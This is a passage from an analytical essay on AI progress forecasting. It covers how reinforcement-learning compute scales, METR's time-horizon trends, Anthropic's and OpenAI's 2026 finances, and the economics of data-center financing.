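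They tested the S-curve on a model with 8 billion parameters. Fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the earliest 1,500, it predicted a ceiling of 0.645, where 1.0 would mean solving every problem. When they extended the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, it leveled off near 0.65. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 1.0. The S-curve was clearly better here, but the test only doubled the compute, a much shorter extrapolation than the one OpenAI made for GPT-4's loss. The experiment was also small by frontier standards. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, the number xAI used for Grok 4, gets through 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour.

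The ceiling is the success rate that one model, trained with one recipe on one set of problems, would approach on similar problems with unlimited compute, so it is not a limit on RL in general. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model reason for longer during training also raised it, and a larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Progress over several years would therefore follow a series of curves with rising ceilings, and the formula doesn't predict how fast the ceilings will rise.

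### How reinforcement learning depends on pretraining

The best attempt so far to join the two stages in one law uses chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models on human games, showed them worked examples, and then used RL on chess puzzles. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they fitted

R = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

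Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is RL compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds g to the success rate, and g is larger for models pretrained on more data. Models with lower pretraining loss also did better after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at 10^20 FLOP of RL. The best share of compute to use for RL grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters.

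If this holds for large language models, the pretraining law still applies as part of a larger law, and a lab that neglects pretraining gets less from its RL. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with a billion parameters trained on mathematical text, which is encouraging, although that model is far smaller than frontier models. The straight line is also only a local approximation, and it fails when a test becomes too easy.

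It can be hard to tell in advance when the line will bend. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter model, and the fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to 350 steps, using almost twice the compute. A run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code bent toward a plateau. Both formulas predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning. This is a serious weakness for forecasts of general AI, which need predictions for the kinds of work that labs have not trained on.

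Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports results from a much larger model. Success on the training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, and accuracy on unseen tasks also rose smoothly. However, Meta chose which tests to show and measured compute only in steps.

Other studies found regularities in how much compute RL needs and how best to run it. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), the compute needed to teach chains of logical steps grew as a power of their length. The exponent ranged from 1.05 for the simplest logic to 2.60 for the richest, so doubling the length took about two to six times the compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute. According to *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), the best number of attempts per problem rises with compute and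 then levels off.

Researchers still disagree about whether RL teaches new abilities or makes a model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. If RL only improves the choice, pretraining sets a firm limit. On mathematics, Cheng and colleagues usually found that RL raised success on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, RL raised the 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. On hard chess puzzles, RL led the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced some wrong ones. RL can therefore make rare solutions common, which for a user may amount to a new ability, but these results don't establish how far RL can go beyond what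 pretraining provides.

### Ord's case that the gains are expensive

OpenAI's charts for o1 show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition exam, rising roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of both RL compute and reasoning length. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord pointed out in November 2025 that the slope for reasoning length is twice as steep. A hundredfold increase in reasoning length raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times the compute to match a hundredfold increase in reasoning length. OpenAI's later chart for o1 and o3 fits this, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

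The reasoning curve has a similar slope for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME and for several OpenAI models on the first ARC-AGI test, though some combinations of model and test level off below 80%. Since a score can't exceed 100%, the straight lines must be the middle of S-curves. If the floor is 0% and the ceiling 100%, the formula above gives a B of about 0.6 for reasoning length and 0.3 for RL. The RL figure is far below the 2 that Khatri and colleagues measured. OpenAI's chart spans two models and a much wider range of compute, so it may trace a series of curves with rising ceilings. That would make the chart a better guide for long-range forecasts than their measurement, and it is much less favorable to RL.

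Ord also compares RL with pretraining. Earlier studies suggested that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the step between GPT generations, improves a model as much as a thousandfold increase in compute at the time of use. Getting the same improvement from RL would take a millionfold increase in RL compute, which is twice as many orders of magnitude as the increase at the time of use. He attributes this to how little the model learns from each operation in RL, because a long attempt yields only a verdict of right or wrong.

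The early gains required little extra compute because labs started with so little RL. If RL compute grows tenfold from 1% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equal compute by July 2025. Ord expected one or two more jumps and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

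Longer reasoning would then be the main way left to use more compute, and labs must pay for it on every query. Ord finds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only slightly better than its likely predecessor when both wrote equally long answers, and that most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens. Harder questions also cost more because they need longer answers. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that the length of correct answers grows approximately as a power of problem size.

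By Ord's figures, scaling up RL can remain worthwhile after it matches pretraining in compute. Ten times the RL compute improves performance about as much as three times the reasoning. Suppose a lab has spent $1 billion on training a model, half of it on RL. Ten times the RL costs another $4.5 billion, while tripling the reasoning adds twice the existing bill for serving users. More RL is therefore cheaper if that bill exceeds $2.25 billion over the model's life. For the next tenfold increase, the bill would have to exceed $22.5 billion. Scaling up RL therefore still reaches a limit, but later for a lab with many users.

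His evidence is also thin. It comes mostly from one company's charts, which give no absolute amounts of compute, and from one kind of exam. He infers from GPT-5's performance that it used ten times as much RL as o3, so GPT-5 isn't independent evidence for the rate.

The main reply to Ord is that labs can turn spending on reasoning into better training, through distillation. A lab lets a model reason at length on many problems, keeps the answers that pass a check, and trains the next model to produce them with less reasoning. The lab pays for the long reasoning once, and every later user benefits. Ord's own comparisons show newer models matching older ones with fewer tokens, though they don't establish that distillation is the cause. OpenAI's o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens, and GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of o3's. When Meta penalized long reasoning in training, its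 model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, then lengthened its answers again and improved further.

Distillation has limits too. Cheng and colleagues trained models on 40,000 mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. On tasks outside mathematics, another Qwen model improved on some and got worse on many, while Google's Gemma got worse on all those tested. Distillation also needs a reliable way to pick out good answers. It seems likely to make any given level of ability steadily cheaper, while the best available performance stays expensive.

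### What a pretraining forecast would have missed

Epoch AI has estimated that reasoning training improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. On the scale behind Epoch's capabilities index, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 points. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained an average of 0.55 points a year, so the switch to reasoning would have equaled eight or nine months of ordinary progress.

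A forecaster who knew in February 2025 how much pretraining compute GPT-5 would use would have predicted from the pretraining law that it would improve on GPT-4.5 only through better methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about 0.3 points a year to capability scores, or 0.15 over the six months between the two releases. The actual gain was 0.56, from 2.09 to 2.65. If You's prediction that no lab will pretrain with 10^27 FLOP before 2027 is right, the same reasoning would also have implied modest progress in 2026. Extending the trend in past capability scores worked much better. A trend line drawn in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's scores.

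The research nonprofit METR tracks progress with time horizons. It has AI agents attempt software tasks, records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and fits

P(success) = σ(β·(log h − log t))

where t is the human time, σ is an S-shaped function, β sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, h measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work by itself. In January, METR (2026) revised its tasks and put GPT-4 at under 4 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320, with a range of 170 to 729 for the last.

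A separate calculation, by ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, covers the first months of 2025. All the estimates show faster progress:

| Measure | Earlier or long-run trend | Recent trend | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score (Ho and colleagues) | 0.352 points a year before April 2024 | 0.689 points a year after | 1.95 |
| Time horizon, original tasks (METR) | Doubled every 196 days from 2019 | Every 109 days from 2024 | 1.8 |
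| Time horizon, revised tasks (METR) | Doubled every 196 days from 2019 | Every 89 days from 2024 | 2.2 |
| Time horizon, early 2025 (ryan_greenblatt) | Doubled every 210 days | Every 135 days | 1.6 |

It is less clear that reasoning models caused the speed-up. Ho and colleagues date the break to about five months before o1, and their method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. Part of the rise in time horizons may also be an artifact. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, so models' time horizons can rise through that range quickly. They did so between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, just as reasoning models arrived. But this can't explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, which was on tasks well above that range.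 The horizon grew more than fivefold in those nine months, doubling in under four months.

The doubling time is also more robust than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, though a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

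Forecasts based on RL compute could instead overestimate progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the rapid growth of RL would bring 8-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. A year of enormous growth in RL compute had made progress perhaps 50% faster, which fits Ord's view that multiplying RL compute brings only small improvements.

In 2026, forecasts were again too low. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, she had guessed that it would reach 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16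 hours.

METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who present the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that measurement is also getting harder, which is a problem for forecasters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. We would expect this pattern if RL helps most where a program can check the answer.

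### Lessons for a more radical change

The arrival of reasoning models supports Alexander's expectation that a new method can take over roughly where the old one stopped. There was no pause, because o1 appeared before GPT-4.5 disappointed. But this was an easy case, because reasoning models kept the transformer, ran on the same chips and started with everything they had learned in pretraining. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that this earlier learning matters a great deal. A successor of the kind LeCun or Byrnes has in mind might have to start without it, so reasoning models are weak evidence of how long such a system would take to catch up.

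Ord estimates that labs increased RL compute about a millionfold while no more than doubling the total cost of training. They could do this because RL started with very little compute, and the same may happen with other new methods. When a method starts with a small share of a lab's compute, its use of compute can grow much faster than the lab's budget for a while, so a burst of progress soon after a change of technology is a poor guide to the long-run rate. A method that needs a whole frontier cluster from the start would get no such burst.

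Even a change as mild as the move to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning may have doubled the pace of progress. If general AI is six years away at the old rate, a lasting doubling would bring it three years closer, and a later technology that halved the old rate would delay it by six years.

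## What company accounts show about revenue and spending

Reinforcement learning is no longer a tiny part of training budgets, so further growth in compute again depends mainly on money. Outsiders had to piece together frontier labs' finances from leaks until October 2026, when Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and later amendments gave investors their first detailed look at a frontier lab's finances.

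News reports about these companies mix several measures that can differ by tens of billions of dollars. Revenue is what a company earned from customers in a past period. Run-rate revenue scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year, so it is higher than actual revenue while sales are growing. Operating profit is revenue minus operating costs, including research, and companies often publish an "adjusted" version that leaves out pay in shares. Cash flow counts money when it arrives or leaves. A compute commitment is a contract to buy or rent capacity later, and most of it affects the other figures only when the capacity comes into use.

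### Anthropic nearly covers its costs

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the half-year and quarterly figures from the amended filing. Subtraction gives the first quarter. In billions of dollars:

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
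|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | −1.7 | −13% |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | +1.0 | 19% |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | −0.6 | 15% |

The headline number in October was Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company worth $100 billion borrows $1 billion through notes that convert into 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises to $500 billion, the notes are worth $5 billion. The accounts then show a $4 billion loss because the company owes something worth $4 billion more, although it has paid out no money. The other shareholders do bear a cost, since they will own a smaller part of a more valuable company. But the loss on the notes doesn't reduce what Anthropic can spend on chips,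 and it grew because investors had become more optimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards the notes as effectively already converted.

The same thing happened in the third quarter. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a nine-month net loss of $104 billion, of which $94 billion was the accounting charge.

The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million is more informative. Anthropic blamed it mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The donation charge alone was more than three times the loss. Anthropic did not disclose how much extra it paid for short-term compute, but a premium of 13% over long-term contracts would also account for the whole loss. So Anthropic was paying extra because it had more customers than it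 had planned for. Underestimating demand is the less worrying mistake for a lab under Amodei's reasoning about ordering early.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, and that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months. Nearly half came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell it compute and compete with it.

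Anthropic's cash flow was better than its operating profit. In the first half, operations brought in $3.9 billion, and capital spending took only $482 million of that, leaving about $3.45 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, was surprised at how small the capital spending was. It was small because Anthropic has been renting chips that other companies bought. Anthropic now plans to buy the equipment for some data centers itself. Based on the cost estimates in Van Nieuwerburgh's study, discussed below, equipment for a one-gigawatt campus costs about $28 billion, about eight times the cash Anthropic had left over in the half-year.

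The profit on each answer is still unclear. Tully reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of compute in the second quarter, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. That ratio includes compute for research as well as for customers. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) splits the half-year's compute into $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research. Those add up to $12.1 billion, but Tully's account implies a total of no more than about $10.3 billion. A serving cost of $2.4 billion is also hard to reconcile with PitchBook's estimate that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter. Revenue per dollar of all compute is the safer number to use, and it is enough to show that sales now cover the research compute too.

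### Why Anthropic's commitments range from $441 billion to $901 billion

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ by a factor of two, mostly because they count different contracts. Tully added up seven agreements worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel $441 billion (70%) of that. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases included. Mowshowitz rounded the total to $800 billion. The amendments then added newer deals, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the latest figure, $900.9 billion.

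| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | Tully | The part of seven large agreements that Anthropic can't cancel |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases |
| $630 billion | Tully | All of the seven agreements |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Compute commitments in the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Purchases and leases in the November 2 amendment |
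| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same, in the November 10 amendment |

The timing of Anthropic's payments matters more than their total. The company owes $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, and the rest is spread over 2031 to 2045. That averages about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030 and about $30 billion a year afterwards. For comparison, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion.

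Kahn reports that most customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. Anthropic has therefore promised its suppliers more than 80 times as much as its customers had promised it.

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate, the company would take in about $288 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030. It would owe $452 billion for compute over that period, and its other costs would add about $85 billion if they stayed at their second-quarter level, leaving a shortfall of roughly $250 billion. In September Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and it has since raised more than $100 billion from its share sale. On these rough assumptions, it could just about pay its bills through 2030 without growing, but it would have nothing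 left for expansion, and a fall in revenue would be much more dangerous.

Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. The commitments look consistent with that, since they are large but well below the $1 trillion a year he once said a lab could order if it trusted its own growth curve.

### OpenAI spends more than twice what it earns

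OpenAI is still a private company, so its figures come from journalists who have talked to investors or seen documents prepared for them. They put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the second quarter and nearly three times as much as a year earlier. The adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that this excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Including it gives the $13.5 billion loss that other outlets reported.

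OpenAI's run-rate revenue has also been disputed. OpenAI told investors that its run rate was roughly $50 billion a year at the end of September. Its revenue for the quarter, multiplied by four, is $40 billion, and it expects about $35 billion for all of 2026. All three figures can be correct. If the run rate is September's revenue times 12, OpenAI took in about $4.2 billion that month and an average of $2.9 billion in July and August. But Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that OpenAI had told investors a month earlier that the run rate was $20 billion higher, or about $70 billion. A forecast of AI spending that used the higher figure as revenue would have assumed twice what OpenAI expects to take in this year.

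According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had planned, which implies an earlier forecast of around $25 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027 while revenue triples to $105 billion. Ignoring differences in timing, adding revenue to cash burn gives cash spending of about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. If OpenAI kept to that spending and revenue only doubled, it would burn $75 billion in 2027.

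In July, OpenAI told investors to expect negative free cash flow of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. It is now trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has had to give investors more time. The money would cover about six months of next year's planned cash burn. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, so borrowing is expensive. Unlike Anthropic, it has no public filing that shows what it owes for compute and when, so it is harder to judge how quickly OpenAI could cut back.

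### Why the two labs differ

| Third quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Operating costs, including pay in shares | 17.5 | 23.5 |
| Operating result | −0.6 | −13.5 |
| Adjusted operating result | about +2.5 | −10.9 |

OpenAI lost about $13 billion more than Anthropic because its revenue was $7 billion lower and its costs were $6 billion higher.

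Part of the revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI comes from accounting. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, notes that Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays $100 through a partner that keeps $20, counting the full sale gives $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, while counting only the company's share gives $80 of revenue and the same profit. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through such partners. If they kept 20%, counting only Anthropic's share would put its revenue at about $15.3 billion, still about 50% more than OpenAI's.

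The more important difference is who the customers are. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay according to how much they use. OpenAI built its business around a consumer chatbot. It began showing advertisements in February, and in August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $1 billion a year, which is small compared with its costs. OpenAI is now moving toward Anthropic's business model. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that its business sales had doubled in the third quarter and now made up more than half of revenue. OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively to win business customers, which is one reason to expect pressure on Anthropic's margin.

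OpenAI's adjusted loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue between the second and third quarters, so its finances are improving relative to its size. But the total loss, which investors have to fund, still grew.

Anthropic's results weaken the claim that frontier labs can't earn enough to pay for their research, but they don't establish that a whole industry of them can. Anthropic earned its revenue while compute was scarce, and OpenAI was losing money partly because it was trying to win Anthropic's customers.

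### Hyperscalers have outspent their cash flow

Much of the data center spending that labs don't cover themselves comes from the companies that rent them computing power. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, Columbia Business School finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh adds up the capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. The total rises from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025 and a projected $800 billion or more in 2026. The projected 2026 total exceeds the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time.

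Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, dates a similar crossing to the third quarter of 2025. The two findings are compatible because they use different measures. The New York Fed compared a single quarter's investment with the companies' operating earnings, while Van Nieuwerburgh compares a full year's investment with cash flow. Cash flow is usually larger than earnings, which are calculated after subtracting depreciation on equipment bought in the past.

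A company that spends more than its operations bring in has to use savings, borrow or have someone else own the asset. Hyperscalers began with ordinary bonds. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) reports that they issued more than $100 billion of these in 2025, mostly with terms of over five years. They have since made more use of leases, joint ventures, loans from private credit funds, and special-purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to own one project and borrow against it.

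*史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*, 许's Chinese summary of Van Nieuwerburgh's findings, gives Meta's Hyperion data center as an example. Meta first planned to build Hyperion itself, but instead kept a minority stake in a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. A vehicle called Beignet borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion. Because Meta owns only a minority of the venture, this debt doesn't appear on its balance sheet. Meta rents the site through five consecutive four-year leases. It can renew or leave at the end of each lease, but if it leaves, it has to make a payment that protects investors against a fall in the site's value. Accounting rules may also keep the later leases and this guarantee off Meta's balance sheet for now, even though Meta will have to honor one or the other.

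The vehicle can absorb only small losses. Its debt equals 90% of its assets, so a 10% fall in their value would wipe out the owners' stake. Its income is about 1.15 times its debt payments, so a drop in income of more than 13% would leave it unable to cover them. Meta's guarantee makes such a drop less likely by returning the risk to Meta.

Such structures have reportedly raised about $1.4 trillion of debt, roughly half of it held by banks. Van Nieuwerburgh worries that nobody can see who would bear the losses, though he does not conclude that AI is a bubble and thinks it is too early to speak of a threat to the whole financial system. These deals let spending grow past what hyperscalers earn, which supports the compute trend for a few more years. They also give banks and credit funds influence over whether the trend continues. Those lenders would receive only their interest if general AI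 arrived, so they have little to gain from the enormous prize that might justify a lab's gamble.

### What a one-gigawatt campus has to earn

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. Scaling up his cost breakdown for a smaller site to one gigawatt gives $28 billion for chips and other computing equipment, $11 billion for buildings and $2 billion for power infrastructure.

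Suppose that the equipment lasts 5 years and the rest lasts 20, and that investors want a return of 10% a year. The equal yearly payment that repays a cost K over n years with a return r is

payment = K·r/(1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

This comes to $7.4 billion a year for the equipment and $1.5 billion for the buildings and power infrastructure. Of the $8.9 billion total, $6.25 billion is depreciation (the cost spread evenly over the years of use) and about $2.7 billion is the return on capital. Running at full power all year takes 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs $0.6 billion at $70 per megawatt-hour. The owner therefore needs about $9.5 billion a year, before staff, repairs and taxes.

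Van Nieuwerburgh's figures also imply about 420,000 chips per gigawatt. If customers rent them 80% of the time, the owner has to charge $3.23 per chip per hour. The answer is very sensitive to how long the chips stay useful:

| Life of equipment | Return | Revenue needed per year | Hourly price per chip at 80% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10% | $13.4 billion | $4.54 |
| 5 years | 10% | $9.5 billion | $3.23 |
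| 7 years | 10% | $7.9 billion | $2.67 |
| 7 years | 6% | $6.8 billion | $2.29 |

The required revenue depends much less on the price of electricity than on how long the chips last. Doubling the electricity price would raise the required revenue by about 6%, whereas cutting the life of the chips from five years to three would raise it by 41%.

A lab that rents the campus has to bring in more than $9.5 billion from its customers, because it also pays staff and uses part of the compute for research. At Anthropic's second-quarter ratio of $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute, the lab would need almost $20 billion of sales per gigawatt. It would need about $14 billion in Amodei's hypothetical steady state, where the ratio is $1.50.

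Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032. Investment would total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year, compared with about 2.2% during the railroad boom of 1870 to 1890. Under the five-year assumptions, the owners of this capacity would need about $1.7 trillion in revenue a year. If labs rented every chip and took in $2.08 for each dollar of rent, their customers would have to pay $3.6 trillion a year.

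Estimates of the AI revenue that the industry needs can run as high as $6 trillion a year, and this calculation gives about that much if it includes the 118 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh expects after 2032. That is a demanding test, since developers can still cancel projects that far off. The calculation also assumes that every chip reaches its final users through a lab. Hyperscalers use many chips for their own advertising and software, where no second company needs a profit margin. If they used half of the 183 gigawatts that way, the requirement would fall to about $2.7 trillion, some of which would appear as higher advertising revenue rather than AI sales.

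Even $2.7 trillion is about 25 times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at their third-quarter rate. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of the 183 gigawatts hasn't been built and doesn't need to earn a return yet, but it shows how much growth the builders are assuming.

### Falling shares and chip rents

Investors became more doubtful in the fall of 2026. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, dropped 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record. The main index of chip makers fell further, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

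Share prices are a noisy guide to what companies can spend, as the weeks after the sell-off showed. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had sold 1.127 billion at $83, worth $93.5 billion. By early December, its market value had slipped from $1.5 trillion to $1.4 trillion. OpenAI was still struggling to raise about a fifth as much as Anthropic's share sale. An investor in both told the *Financial Times* that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". Investors were still funding AI, but they had become much more selective about which companies they backed.

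Chip rental prices are a more direct signal, but the evidence on them conflicts. Anthropic was paying a premium for short-term compute as late as September, and in November Thoelcke described customers lined up for years. By early December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. These reports may all be right, since the newest chips can be scarce while older ones are in surplus.

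A lasting 20% fall in rents would cut the return on the campus in the example from 10% to about 3%, less than many lenders would accept. Labs would gain only on the chips they rent at short notice. Anthropic would still pay the agreed price on contracts it can't cancel, while a rival that had waited could rent the same chips for less and undercut it. Ordering early carries this risk even if demand for AI keeps growing, as long as supply grows faster.

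### Where revenue is still missing

Frontier AI now has a business model. Anthropic's sales covered nearly all its operating costs in the third quarter, including the compute for its next models, and its operations generated cash in the first half. OpenAI's revenue is growing fast but covers only about 43% of its operating costs. A compute forecast that includes OpenAI's plans for 2027 will hold only if investors supply another $40 billion or revenue beats a target that already requires it to triple.

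The gap between revenue and spending is largest for the companies that build the data centers. If the five largest spenders put all of this year's $800 billion into campuses at $41 billion per gigawatt, they would get about 19.5 gigawatts, which would need to earn roughly $186 billion a year. The combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew by about $89 billion from last year's third quarter to this year's. Even if they paid that entire increase to data center owners, it would cover less than half of the $186 billion. The rest has to come from other cloud customers and the hyperscalers' own products, and company accounts don't separate that income clearly enough to show whether it does.

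The hyperscalers' order books are less secure than they seem. Anthropic alone has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. It can be relied on to pay only if its own customers, most of whom can leave at short notice, keep buying more each year.

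## How long compute can keep growing, and what a slowdown would do

Even with paying customers and willing investors, the leading labs can't grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips forever. They have done so until now because they started with a small share of those chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. During that year the world's total roughly tripled, while OpenAI's quadrupled.

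OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's AI computing power is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had as much computing power as 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips (90% range 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic as much as 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million). The world total depends on how long buyers take to install their chips. If they take three months, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running and the two labs had 18% of it. If they take six months, the total was 12 million and their share was 24%.

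### When labs run out of room

If a group of labs starts with share s and multiplies its compute by a each year while the world multiplies its total by b, the group's share after t years is

share = s·(a/b)^t

Epoch's illustration starts with a 20% share and assumes that the part grows 4 times a year while the total grows 3 times. The share then doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 84% in five, which Epoch rounds to about 80%.

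More recent figures suggest there is less room. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continues, the world's total will eventually grow at the same rate. Other labs are expanding too. The explorer's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of 16 million.

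| Group | Starting share | World growth per year | Years until the share reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 3 times | 5.6 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 2.5 times | 3.4 |
| Five largest labs | 38% | 3 times | 3.3 |
| Five largest labs | 38% | 2.5 times | 2.0 |

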